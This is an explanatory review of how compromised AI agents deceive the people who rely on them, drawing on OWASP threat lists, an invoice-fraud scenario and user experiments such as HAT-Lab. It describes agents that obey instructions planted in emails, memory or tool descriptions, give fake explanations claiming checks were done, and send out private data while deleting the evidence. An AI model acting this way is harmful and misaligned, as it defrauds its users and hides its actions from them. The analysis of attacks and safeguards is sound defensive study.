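# How compromised AI agents manipulate the people who trust them, and how well safeguards work

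## How an AI agent can be turned against the person using it

An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model (the text-generating software behind chatbots) and can act for its user as well as talk. It may search the web, read a mailbox, send messages or pay bills. People tend to accept much of what an agent gives them, since checking all of it would use up the time the agent saved. An attacker who gains influence over an agent can exploit that habit to feed the user false information, sway a decision, or conceal something the agent has done. The user has less reason to doubt a falsehood from the agent than one in a stranger's email, because they chose the agent and have relied on it before.

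Unlike a plain chatbot, an AI agent can act. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planning a holiday. A chatbot can write out the best travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. In offices, agents often take the form of a "copilot", an assistant with access to an employee's email, files, calendar and customer records. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a typical case, a finance team that uses Microsoft Copilot Studio to build an agent for handling vendor invoices. The agent connects to the firm's list of approved vendors and to its Outlook mail.

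Much of the vocabulary for attacks on agents comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of seventeen threats, starts from what agents typically do: plan the steps toward a goal, remember earlier steps or sessions, and use tools. All of this passes through the language model as text, and the model has no firm way to separate the text it should obey from the text it should only read. A sentence in a stranger's email can therefore work as a command. In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In what follows, a compromised agent is one whose replies or actions an attacker has influenced without the user knowing.

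### Human Manipulation, threat T15

In number 15 in the catalogue, "Human Manipulation", OWASP argues that people who deal directly with an agent come to trust it, which makes them less sceptical, more reliant on its answers and more willing to leave it freedom to act. It says attackers can then use the agent to manipulate its user, spread misinformation or take covert actions.

That story assumes that trust makes users less sceptical, and that outsiders can take control of an agent's replies. Experiments on users are needed to test the first claim and measure the size of the effect, but the T15 entry cites none. The second claim can be checked by security testing, and incidents in deployed products have already shown that it is true.

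A person's implicit trust in an agent is different from overreliance on it. Implicit trust is accepting the agent's output without deliberately deciding to trust it. Overreliance is acting on output that a check would have shown to be wrong. Someone who copies a correct phone number from an agent without thinking shows implicit trust but comes to no harm. Overreliance also requires an error, which an attacker can supply at a time they choose.

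"Covert actions" do not quite fit under the heading of manipulation. In an example that OWASP classifies as a different threat, deceptive behaviour, a copilot emails private data out while giving the user a good summary of the inbox. The user is misled only about what else the agent did. People trust more than an agent's statements, since they also assume that an agent that returned the right answer did nothing else.

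In the central T15 cases, though, the user takes the harmful action. Security engineers use the phrase "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. An agent with wide permissions is an obvious candidate, but in these cases the deputy is the user. For example, an attacker can use the agent to mislead a clerk into authorising a payment that the agent could never make itself. The clerk can still authorise that payment even if the agent's own permissions are cut back.

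OWASP distinguishes human manipulation (T15) from another threat to human oversight, in which attackers overwhelm a reviewer with requests until the reviewer tires and approves them carelessly. Human manipulation can succeed with a single believable answer, even when the person is rested and competent.

### What ASI09 adds

On December 9, 2025, OWASP (2025) published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 contributors. Its ninth entry, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". The older catalogue stayed in force, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced an updated version of it, synchronised with the new list, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

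A month later, in *Agentic Security* (2026), John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, defined the problem as attackers exploiting users' over-trust "through deception, emotional manipulation, or fake explainability", which leads to unsafe or fraudulent human approvals. The summary slide is labelled "Release Candidate". Fake explainability means a plausible account of the agent's reasoning that does not match what produced the answer.

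ASI09 lists more of the means of manipulation than T15 does. In T15's examples, a user pays or clicks on something during ordinary work, whereas ASI09 concerns the person whose job is to give or refuse approval, so the attack targets a step that many organisations add for safety. ASI09 also describes a looser mechanism. Attackers in T15 "coerce" the agent, but in Sotiropoulos's account of ASI09 they inject misleading context and the agent repeats it, which it can do without disobeying anyone.

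In his example, a copilot reports that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and a finance operator approves it. The payment is fraudulent, and a false entry in the agent's stored memory had influenced the verification. Because the false statement is about the check itself, even a careful operator who asked whether the payment had been verified would be told confidently that it had.

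It is less clear whether ASI09 also covers harm that no attacker caused. Sotiropoulos describes attackers, but in the one-line version, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe polished explanations misleading human operators and mention no attacker. Firms that sell security training read the category broadly. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* attributes the danger to "attackers or unsafe designs", and Snyk's *Human-agent trust exploitation* includes unintentional abuse of trust. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* broadens the harm in a different way, by including the extraction of sensitive data from users. The broad reading is useful for designing approval screens, because a bad screen fails in the same way whoever caused the error. However, it makes it harder to estimate how often attackers succeed, because it mixes fraud with accidents.

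The launch announcement also gives less evidence for ASI09 than for most of the other risks. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that none of the ten is theoretical and name an incident for six of them, but not for ASI09.

### The invoice fraud in four stages

OWASP illustrates T15 with an example of invoice fraud. An attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make a business copilot replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's own, and a user who trusts the answer wires the money. The attack has four stages, which this section calls intake, reply, belief and payment.

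Suppose an accounts clerk owes a supplier money and asks the copilot where to send it.

Hostile material reaches the agent at intake. It might be an email in the clerk's inbox, which the copilot opens while gathering background on the supplier. The clerk may never read that email. At this point, no money has moved and nobody has done anything unusual.

The copilot then replies with the supplier's name, the right invoice number, the right amount and the attacker's account number. This is a manipulated response, one that an attacker has shaped to influence the user's beliefs or actions. Only the account number is false, and few people would know the right one by heart.

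Unlike an ordinary software exploit, this attack has a stage where the clerk must believe the agent's answer. The clerk could expose the swap by comparing the number with the approved vendor list or by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file. But the question and answer were routine, and nothing in the exchange prompts the clerk to check.

The clerk then logs in under their own name, passes the bank's security steps and sends the money. Every system involved records an authorised employee making a payment within their authority. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* notes that, across the category as a whole, the human performs the final, audited action and the agent's part in it is hidden. Snyk adds that the log entry is the same whether the person reviewed the request carefully or approved it on reflex.

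The attack needs all four stages, which gives a simple way to read the evidence on it. If *I* is the chance that hostile material reaches the agent, *R* the chance that the agent then gives the false reply, *B* the chance that the user believes the reply and *P* the chance that a user who believes it goes on to pay, each taken given that the earlier stages have succeeded, then

chance of loss = *I* × *R* × *B* × *P*.

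As an invented example, if an agent that reads a planted email gives the false number one time in ten, and half the clerks who receive the number believe it and pay, then one in twenty planted emails that reach the agent leads to a loss. Halving either figure halves the losses. A test of whether agents follow planted instructions measures only *R*. An experiment in which people receive false advice from an agent measures *B*, and sometimes *P*, with *R* set to one by design. Neither result estimates how often people lose money. Attackers can also repeat the attempt easily, so losses can add up even when the product is small.

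Some agents can pay bills without asking the user. An attacker can exploit such an agent to make a payment without convincing the user of anything, an attack OWASP calls tool misuse. Asking the user to confirm each payment is usually an improvement, but it shifts the attack from the software to the user, whom the attacker must now deceive into approving the payment.

### Ways in

The invoice fraud starts with material the agent reads, such as email, web pages or shared documents. This route needs the least access, since anyone can send an email. A second route is stored memory. A false or slanted note that the agent saves in one session can affect its answers long afterwards, and Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant lasting preferences for their own products in AI assistants this way. A third route is altered tools, since an agent largely accepts a connected tool's description and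 output without checking them. Microsoft reports attacks of this kind against a growing range of business agents in 2026. The fourth route is the standing instructions that a company gives its agent, which users normally never see. An intruder can change these instructions, or the company itself can write them with a hidden aim.

That last possibility stretches the word "attacker", since a shop whose assistant quietly steers customers toward the goods with the highest margin has not broken into anything. But the customer is in much the same position, because the reply serves someone else's purpose and the customer cannot see whose.

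### Persuasion, error and phishing

Manipulation here means influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgment. Persuasion gives reasons openly and leaves the other person free to weigh them. For example, an agent is persuading if it recommends the more expensive insurance policy, explains why, and mentions that the insurer pays for the service.

Persuasion is harder to tell from manipulation when the reasons given are good. An assistant with a planted preference for one supplier might recommend that supplier using only true statements. This is still manipulation, because the user takes the reply for a fair survey of the market when an interested party chose what went into it. A workable test is to tell the user who influenced the selection and see whether the advice still persuades them. Open persuasion mostly passes. Advice from a planted preference may pass too,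 if the supplier really is the best on offer. The user has then lost nothing, but had no chance to allow for the bias. Fake explanations are more clearly manipulative. They look like reasons, and they work because people are less wary when someone shows their working.

An honest error is a false answer that nobody designed to mislead the user. Language models sometimes state invented facts fluently, which is called hallucination, and a clerk can lose money by paying into an invented account number just as they can with one planted by an attacker. But a hallucinated number will almost never match a thief's account, while an attacker's number will match every time, and the attacker can choose the largest invoice of the quarter.

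The hardest case to fit into the definitions is a forged invoice that carries the attacker's bank details but no hidden instructions. When the clerk asks the copilot which account the invoice gives, the copilot reads it out correctly. Snyk describes the general pattern, in which an adversary can craft inputs that the agent will turn into a convincing recommendation while behaving correctly throughout.

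The agent is compromised under the definition above, because an attacker has shaped its reply without the user knowing. The clerk has certainly been the target of manipulation. But this was not prompt injection, since the agent followed no planted command, and its answer is hard to call an error because it was correct for the question asked. The problem is that the clerk asked what the document contained but needed to know where to send the money. A better agent might notice that the number differs from the one on the vendor list and mention it. Ensuring that the agent obeys only its user would not help. The case fits ASI09 well, because that category includes echoed context, but fits T15 badly, because T15 involves a coerced agent. This is probably the best practical argument for ASI09, the newer category.

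An agent can do similar damage through a mistake that no attacker prompted. In a teaching story from Snyk, a security engineer who has come to rely on an agent approves its advice to switch off a data-protection rule for two hours. The advice leaves out the step of switching the rule back on. Two weeks later, an intruder on a contractor's laptop takes several thousand customer records that the rule would have protected. The engineer relied too much on the agent, but nobody manipulated the engineer, and the intruder took advantage of a gap that already existed.

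In ordinary phishing, an outsider poses as someone the victim trusts. The victim reads the hostile message directly and has at least a chance to notice an odd address, a strange tone or an unexpected request. With a compromised agent, the agent reads the hostile message and the user reads the agent's reply. The user started the conversation, and the reply appears in the expected window, in the usual style, often with correct details about the user's own affairs. Checking the sender won't reveal the attack, because the reply really does come from the firm's copilot.

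One OWASP example combines manipulation by an agent with conventional phishing. A compromised assistant tells its user to click a link for a security update, and the link leads to a phishing site that takes over the user's account. The user's training in spotting suspicious emails doesn't help, because the link came from the assistant, but tools that block known phishing sites can still stop the attack. Those tools would not stop the invoice fraud, where the money goes through an ordinary bank to an ordinary account. An agent that isn't compromised in the strict sense can also pass on a phishing attack by summarising a phishing email. "IT asks you to reset your password today" is a fair summary, but it leaves out the misspelt sender address that would have given the email away.

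### Where each safeguard acts

For T15, OWASP recommends monitoring whether the agent's behaviour fits its defined role, restricting its tools, limiting its ability to print links, and filtering manipulated replies with guardrails, moderation services or a second model. A guardrail is any check outside the main model that blocks, alters or flags its inputs or outputs. All of these measures act on the agent, and none warns the user, even though the threat depends on the user's trust. The catalogue's practical playbooks also don't match this list. The playbook that OWASP assigns to human manipulation deals mostly with reviewer fatigue and unexpected changes in an agent's goals. The T15 measures on tools, roles and filtered replies reappear in a playbook assigned to other threats, so a team that followed the index alone would miss them.

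Set against the four stages, the main safeguards line up as follows.

| Safeguard | Stage | What it can do about the invoice fraud | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool restriction: limits on tools, data, links and permissions | Intake, and any action the agent takes itself | Keep strangers' email away from an agent that answers payment questions | A false number in plain text, which needs no tool beyond reading |
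| Role monitoring: comparing the agent's conduct with its role and the user's request | Between intake and reply | Flag an agent that takes bank details from an email when it should use the vendor list | A reply that looks like exactly what the user asked for |
| Moderation model: a separate model that classifies text against a policy | The finished reply, before the user sees it | Catch a suspicious link or pressure to act at once | A polite, accurate-looking reply with one wrong number |
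| Warning to the user | Belief | Prompt the clerk to compare the number with the vendor list | A clerk who ignores it, or has no quick way to check |

The safeguards in the middle two rows have particular trouble with the invoice fraud. A moderation model that sees only the text of the reply can't detect it, because a wrong account number looks like a right one. The model would need the vendor list, and with that list, a simple comparison of two numbers would catch the fraud without a model. Role monitoring is more likely to catch it if it covers where the agent got its answer as well as the answer itself. The link scam is easier to stop. An agent that cannot print links cannot pass on a malicious one, though it could still tell the user in words where to go.

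Nothing in the table acts on the payment. OWASP recommends explicit user approval before an agent uses a tool for financial functions. This protects against an agent that pays on its own, but in the invoice fraud the agent's reply has already deceived the person who would approve the payment. Snyk proposes instead that a separate system, which doesn't see the agent's explanation, decide whether an action may go ahead, and that reviewers have one-click access to the original evidence. These design recommendations have no trial results behind them, but the reasoning is sound for this case. A payment system that compares every account number with the approved vendor list would stop the transfer however convincing the copilot had been. It would also stop payment of the forged invoice, which contains no planted instructions for a search to find.

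## Theory and experiments on why people stop checking

The clerk in the invoice fraud could open the approved vendor list but does not. Researchers have offered four main explanations for lapses like this: people generally tend to defer to automated systems, they apply social habits to software that acts like a person, they take fluent writing as a sign of competence, and checking takes effort. All four can affect the same person. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an AI system gives wrong answers with no attacker present. These experiments are relevant to *B*, the chance that a user believes a false reply.

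### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and examine it too little. Psychologists were using the term by the 1990s. A related idea is complacency, in which the supervisor of a reliable machine has little to do, so their attention drifts and they lose the practice they would need to step in.

People who use AI at work describe something similar. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users about times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. One checked the AI's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another would ask a coding agent to build something, try a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

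The same team then gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes it had a silent fault that the checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the faults that made the checks fail but often missed the silent ones, while feeling confident in their work. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers taking a related shortcut, treating passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Silent faults can also occur outside code, such as a wrong account number in a tidy reply.

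These results describe how people stop checking better than they explain why. Some of the interviewees said they chose not to check because they were in a hurry or the task did not matter much, so the word "bias", which suggests a flaw that people cannot help, does not fit them well. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

### Human manner and fluent answers

A conversational agent also invites the trust that people give one another. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) draw on research known as "Computers Are Social Actors", which holds that people apply social rules to machines without meaning to. They add that fluent, confident behaviour makes an agent a more credible source. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and likewise argue that trust in chatbots often depends on human-like framing,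 apparent authority and fluency, and matches accuracy poorly.

This is plausible because fluency is a fair clue to knowledge among people. Someone who writes clearly about tax law has usually studied it. But a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, and an attacker who controls its reply gets that fluency without extra effort.

There is less direct evidence. Isolating the effect of a human manner would require giving people the same wrong answers in a warm style and a flat one, which the reliance experiments described below did not do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues came closest, using scripted conversations with 150 people. Participants flagged replies in which the chatbot implied human feelings or experience more often than any other kind of manipulation, but still only 14% of the time, and they followed the accompanying recommendation 73.3% of the time. The study had no matching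 replies without the human touches, so we can't tell how much those touches influenced people. The evidence on fluency has the same gap, because the experiments tested only fluent wrong answers.

People also accept wrong answers from a system that hardly acts like a person. In the maze experiments described next, the researchers called the system "the AI" and its answers "suggestions" to keep social trust out of the results. Participants still accepted many of its mistakes.

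### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is largely a choice, though not always a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Earlier experiments had found that an AI system's explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because reading those explanations took as much work as doing the task.

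Researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

In the first study, people shown only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, which is consistent with people checking less when checking is harder. Half the participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route ran through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the easy and medium ones. The second study replaced the highlighted line with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). People then accepted more wrong suggestions than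 with the highlighted line, and about as many as with no explanation.

In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In the fourth study, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. The fifth study estimated the value of the explanations in money, and people valued them more when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

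The pattern fits the theory well, but every explanation in these studies was honest, and anyone who followed the line could see the AI's mistakes on the screen. The fake explanations in OWASP's ASI09 category are designed to show no such mistakes. If a compromised copilot reports that "policy requirements were verified", the user sees no error to catch. An explanation helps against an attacker only if it leads the user to evidence that the attacker does not control, such as the vendor list.

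Making an agent's work easier to check is also harder than making a maze easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer and displays a log of its steps. People missed small but important errors in the long standard log. A redesigned display cut the time they spent finding errors.

### A model of when a user stops

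A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how sensible people can end up checking nothing. Suppose that a user checks an answer only when

estimated error rate × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Suppose an undetected error costs the user $1,000 and a check costs $5. After seeing *n* answers from the agent, all correct, the user estimates the chance that the next is wrong as 1/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for someone who began by thinking every possible error rate equally likely. A new user puts the chance of error at one half, so the expected loss from not checking is $500 and a check is clearly worthwhile. After 98 correct answers, the expected loss is $10. After 198, it is $1,000/200 = $5, which equals the cost of a check, so the user stops checking.

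In general, the user stops checking after (loss ÷ cost) − 2 correct answers. If the loss is 1,000 and a check costs 50, for example because the user has to phone a supplier who rarely answers, the user stops after 18. If a check costs 1, the user stops after 998. The model also assumes that a check always catches the error. If a check costs 5 and catches only half of the errors, as a generic test might, it is worth half as much and the user stops after 98.

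If answer 199 turns out to be wrong, the same rule gives an error rate of 2/201, or about 1%, and an expected loss of nearly 10. The user therefore goes back to checking and needs another 199 correct answers before stopping again. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had a similar experience after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

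### Why past accuracy is a poor guide to attack

The user in the model has reasoned well about ordinary error. What 198 correct answers measure is how often the agent goes wrong on normal material, when nobody is trying to interfere. Whether someone has planted a false account number in today's email is a separate matter, and the expected loss needs a separate term for it:

(chance of ordinary error × its loss) + (chance of attack × its loss).

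A long run of correct answers shrinks the first term but may barely change the second. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one payment query in a thousand involves an attack, and that the attacker waits for an invoice of 50,000. The second term is then 50, ten times the cost of a check, just when the agent's record gives the user reason to stop checking.

The 198 answers without an attack would be evidence that attacks are rare if attacks arrived at random and at a steady rate. But an attacker may discover the company only this week, and can choose which payment to go after. The attacker also doesn't have to earn the user's trust, because the agent has already earned it through months of honest work.

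The user's count of correct answers can also be wrong, because someone who has stopped checking learns about errors only when something visibly fails. If a compromised agent replaces a supplier's bank details with a thief's, the payment still goes through, and the user will probably count the answer as correct until the supplier asks for the money. It therefore makes more sense to decide what to check by what someone could steal if the answer were false than by the agent's record. A change of bank details is worth checking however good that record is.

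### How often people follow wrong answers

Newer experiments use chatbots in place of maze solvers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and most could consult a built-in assistant running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

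In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on a little over half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure doesn't isolate the assistant's influence, because people who chose to ask were probably more ready to trust the reply, and some would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without help. Across all the questions the assistant would have got wrong, including those where people didn't consult it, they asked it and followed its answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

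People without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. With access to it, they got 71.0% right when the assistant was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. Average confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the assistant's answers were faulty.

Rewards and feedback helped participants reject faulty answers in the third experiment. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they received, versus 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more distrustful of the assistant.

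The effort of checking explains that improvement, but it doesn't explain the remaining errors as well. These participants could see that the assistant was often wrong and had money at stake, yet they still followed it on more than half of the faulty answers. When they had to answer one question without it, 64.2% got it right. When the assistant was available and wrong, they got 45.5% right. Twenty cents may have been too little to motivate much thought, but a gap that large suggests that a ready-made answer also sways people for reasons other than the effort of checking it.

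Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a different step, deciding whether to answer at all. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any of them.

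In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask for AI advice. A replication found 44% and 3%. When the researchers displayed the advice automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

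Money made less difference in that same experiment. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions. It also raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%, still far below the 33% among people without AI.

These rates do not transfer directly to an office. The participants had only pennies at stake and, in the film experiments, little to check the answer against. A clerk may have a vendor list to check and a job to lose, which should make them more careful. But the laboratory assistants were wrong half the time or more, and a business would soon stop using a copilot that failed so often. A clerk whose copilot has been right for months has much better grounds for trusting it, and so may be easier to fool when it is wrong.

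### Acting on advice outside the laboratory

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice in their own lives, which experiments with puzzles cannot show. Participants from a representative UK sample talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed the advice. In the November 2025 version of the study, which had 2,302 participants, 75.6% said they had. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite larger figures for the trial, 6,474 participants and up to 79%, which appear to come from another version.

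In the comparison group, where people chatted about their hobbies, 59.5% also reported following advice from the conversation, so the advice sessions added about 16 percentage points. All of these figures are self-reported.

The cost-benefit account implies that people should become warier as the stakes rise, but in the trial the researchers found no clear drop in compliance with higher-stakes advice. Participants reported following more than 60% of the high-stakes recommendations, even though they had been told to treat the advice with caution. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised compliance from 73.6% to 77.7%, which matters for agents that can read a user's email.

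However, following this advice was mostly not overreliance. The researchers screened out harmful replies, and found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful even before screening. Many people may have correctly judged that the suggestions were sensible. The trial shows that people act on a chatbot's advice in matters important to them, but not how many would have acted on bad advice.

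### When people distrust algorithms

Shaw and Nave cite older research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) on "algorithm aversion", in which people often used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. They contrast it with work by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) on "algorithm appreciation", in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's in structured tasks.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or never. As a group, they did about as well as people without access to it, whether or not it was giving wrong answers. They reported less trust in AI and more enjoyment of effortful thinking than the other participants, but scored no higher on a short intelligence test. An attack that depends on an agent's reply cannot deceive someone who never asks the agent, but that person also loses the benefit of its correct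 answers, which was large in these experiments.

People can both overrely on algorithms and be averse to them, because the aversion typically starts when they see an error. In the model above, a single visible error is enough to make a person start checking again. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during their main trials partly because people react so strongly to seeing an algorithm fail. In the invoice fraud, the user sees the failure only after the money has gone, so the resulting distrust might protect the next payment but not the first.

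### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that many people trust chatbots a good deal. In a UK poll, Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), 48% of those who use AI for personal advice said they trusted it at least as much as a friend or relative. About 18% of people had made a personal decision based only on a chatbot's advice, as had 40% of Generation Z. Uswitch is a commercial comparison site, so these numbers are best treated as rough. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice were more comfortable afterwards consulting it than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. But comfort is not quite the same as trust, since people can find it easier to ask a machine about an embarrassing rash without believing that it knows more than a doctor.

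People who say they trust an AI more are somewhat more likely to follow its bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a trust score one standard deviation higher went with about three and a half times the odds of following a faulty answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.22 between trust and going along with manipulative recommendations, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Both teams measured trust after the task, so the task itself may have influenced the trust ratings.

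People are much less reliable when they describe their own vigilance. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they would not directly use AI output for a high-value task, but participants in the UK advice trial reported following most of the high-stakes advice they received. Li and colleagues found the widest gap when they tested people with agents compromised to act against them. In that study, 75.3% felt confident that they could spot AI risks, but 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

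## Experiments in which a compromised agent deceives its user

The assistants in the reliance experiments gave wrong answers, but nobody had compromised them. In a smaller set of studies, which more closely resemble the invoice fraud, researchers compromise an agent or chatbot, give it to people who don't know it has been compromised, and observe what those people do. In the largest of these studies, Li and colleagues had 303 people work in a mock workplace called HAT-Lab (the Human-Agent Trust Laboratory).

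### Nine tasks in a mock workplace

The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. Of these, 89% had a degree, 39% worked in IT and half used language models every day. Each completed three of nine tasks with the help of an agent running on GPT-4o. The tasks used realistic materials such as a working mailbox, CVs and a software project. In trial runs the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so almost every participant faced one in every task.

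Five of the agents went wrong because of something they read. A hidden note in a CV led the hiring agent to overrate one candidate, and a tampered questionnaire led the medical agent to report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. The search agent stopped searching and invented its citations. A comment in a job applicant's code skewed another agent's assessment of the code. The agent that wrote cover letters spelt "University" as "Universität".

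Three more agents failed because of what they had stored. The coding agent recommended a malicious software package. The email agent sent private details to an attacker and then deleted the evidence. The secretary agent copied a note about recent heart surgery into a flight booking. This was closer to a fault than an attack, since no outsider prompted it. In the ninth task, the travel agent relied on a ride-booking tool with a false description and added $10 to a competitor's fare.

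Each participant got one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw an icon and a short warning beside every reply. The rest saw a dialog box that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before going on.

The researchers later asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, then checked whether participants could describe what had gone wrong.

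### How often people noticed

With the disclaimer, people noticed something odd 8.6% of the time and identified the attack 2.7% of the time. The rate of noticing rose to 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Li and colleagues also report 17.2% for the alert. They call this noticing, but it is probably the rate of correct identification, because they compare it with the 2.7%.

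The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel booking | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, since anyone can glance over a letter or look up a citation, but checking an itinerary takes work. That agrees with the maze experiments, but they did not measure the effort, and another explanation fits equally well. The search and cover-letter agents left the evidence visible in their replies, whereas the email agent had deleted it, so even if the alert prompted people to look, there was little left to find. The samples are also small. If the 60 people whom the tables place in the alert group were spread evenly over the tasks, about 20 did each one, so 15% is three people and 50% is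 ten.

Li and colleagues describe their headline figure of 8.6% as the share of participants who noticed an attack, but it seems to be a share of completed tasks. Their tables put 183 people in the disclaimer group. No whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%, but 47 of the 549 tasks they completed does. Elsewhere the researchers count 85 of all 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. Both figures can be right, because each person had three chances to notice and some worked under stronger warnings.

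The group sizes are uncertain. The text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages fit the tables. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce a split this uneven, so it is unclear how people came to be in each warning group.

According to the tables' figures, people noticed something in 36 of 180 tasks with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert. If the two warnings worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. This is therefore weak evidence that the alert works better than the reminder, although both did much better than the disclaimer.

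Every participant saw some warning, so the study doesn't measure how often people notice an attack without one. The disclaimer group probably comes close, since only 24% of them noticed the disclaimer. The alert had an advantage because the researchers had planted the attacks, whereas a real product would have to detect them. The researchers also give no rate of false alarms on harmless replies, and people who see many false alarms may learn to click past alerts. Even with the alert, people reported nothing odd in three-quarters of the tasks.

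The timing of the question also matters, but it is unclear. The researchers say they asked it after all three tasks, but each published questionnaire covers a single task, and the sample one goes on to describe the attack. Participants who filled one in after each task would have known by the second task that the agents might be compromised, which should have made them more alert than ordinary users. If they filled them all in at the end, some may have forgotten a small oddity from 20 minutes earlier.

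### Experts and sceptics

In what Li and colleagues call the "Expert's Paradox", people with advanced IT or coding skills were less likely than others to notice anything wrong under all three warnings: 6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. In the task with the malicious package, none of the professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. The proposed reason is that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but trust the process behind it.

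The gap is too small to support that conclusion, and the researchers report no statistical test of it. Counts reconstructed from their percentages are 44 of 357 tasks for the professionals and 84 of 552 for the others (12% against 15%). Chance would produce a gap at least that big about one time in five. The 8.1% was probably three people out of 37. Participants also faced different tasks, because the researchers reserved the coding and medical ones for people with relevant backgrounds. A safer reading is that technical skill gave no visible protection. People with a master's degree or doctorate did worse by a wider margin (4.6% against 10.7%), which is harder to attribute to chance, but their degrees could be in any subject and so don't show expertise in computing.

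According to Li and colleagues, a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does, did protect people. Participants who said they had relied on their own judgment noticed something 19.6% of the time, which implies about 11% for the rest. Those who put little trust in the agent's output during the task noticed 23% of the time, against 7% for those who trusted it more. However, people gave these answers in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything. Someone who has just spotted an invented citation will naturally report low trust, so noticing may have caused the low trust rather than the reverse.

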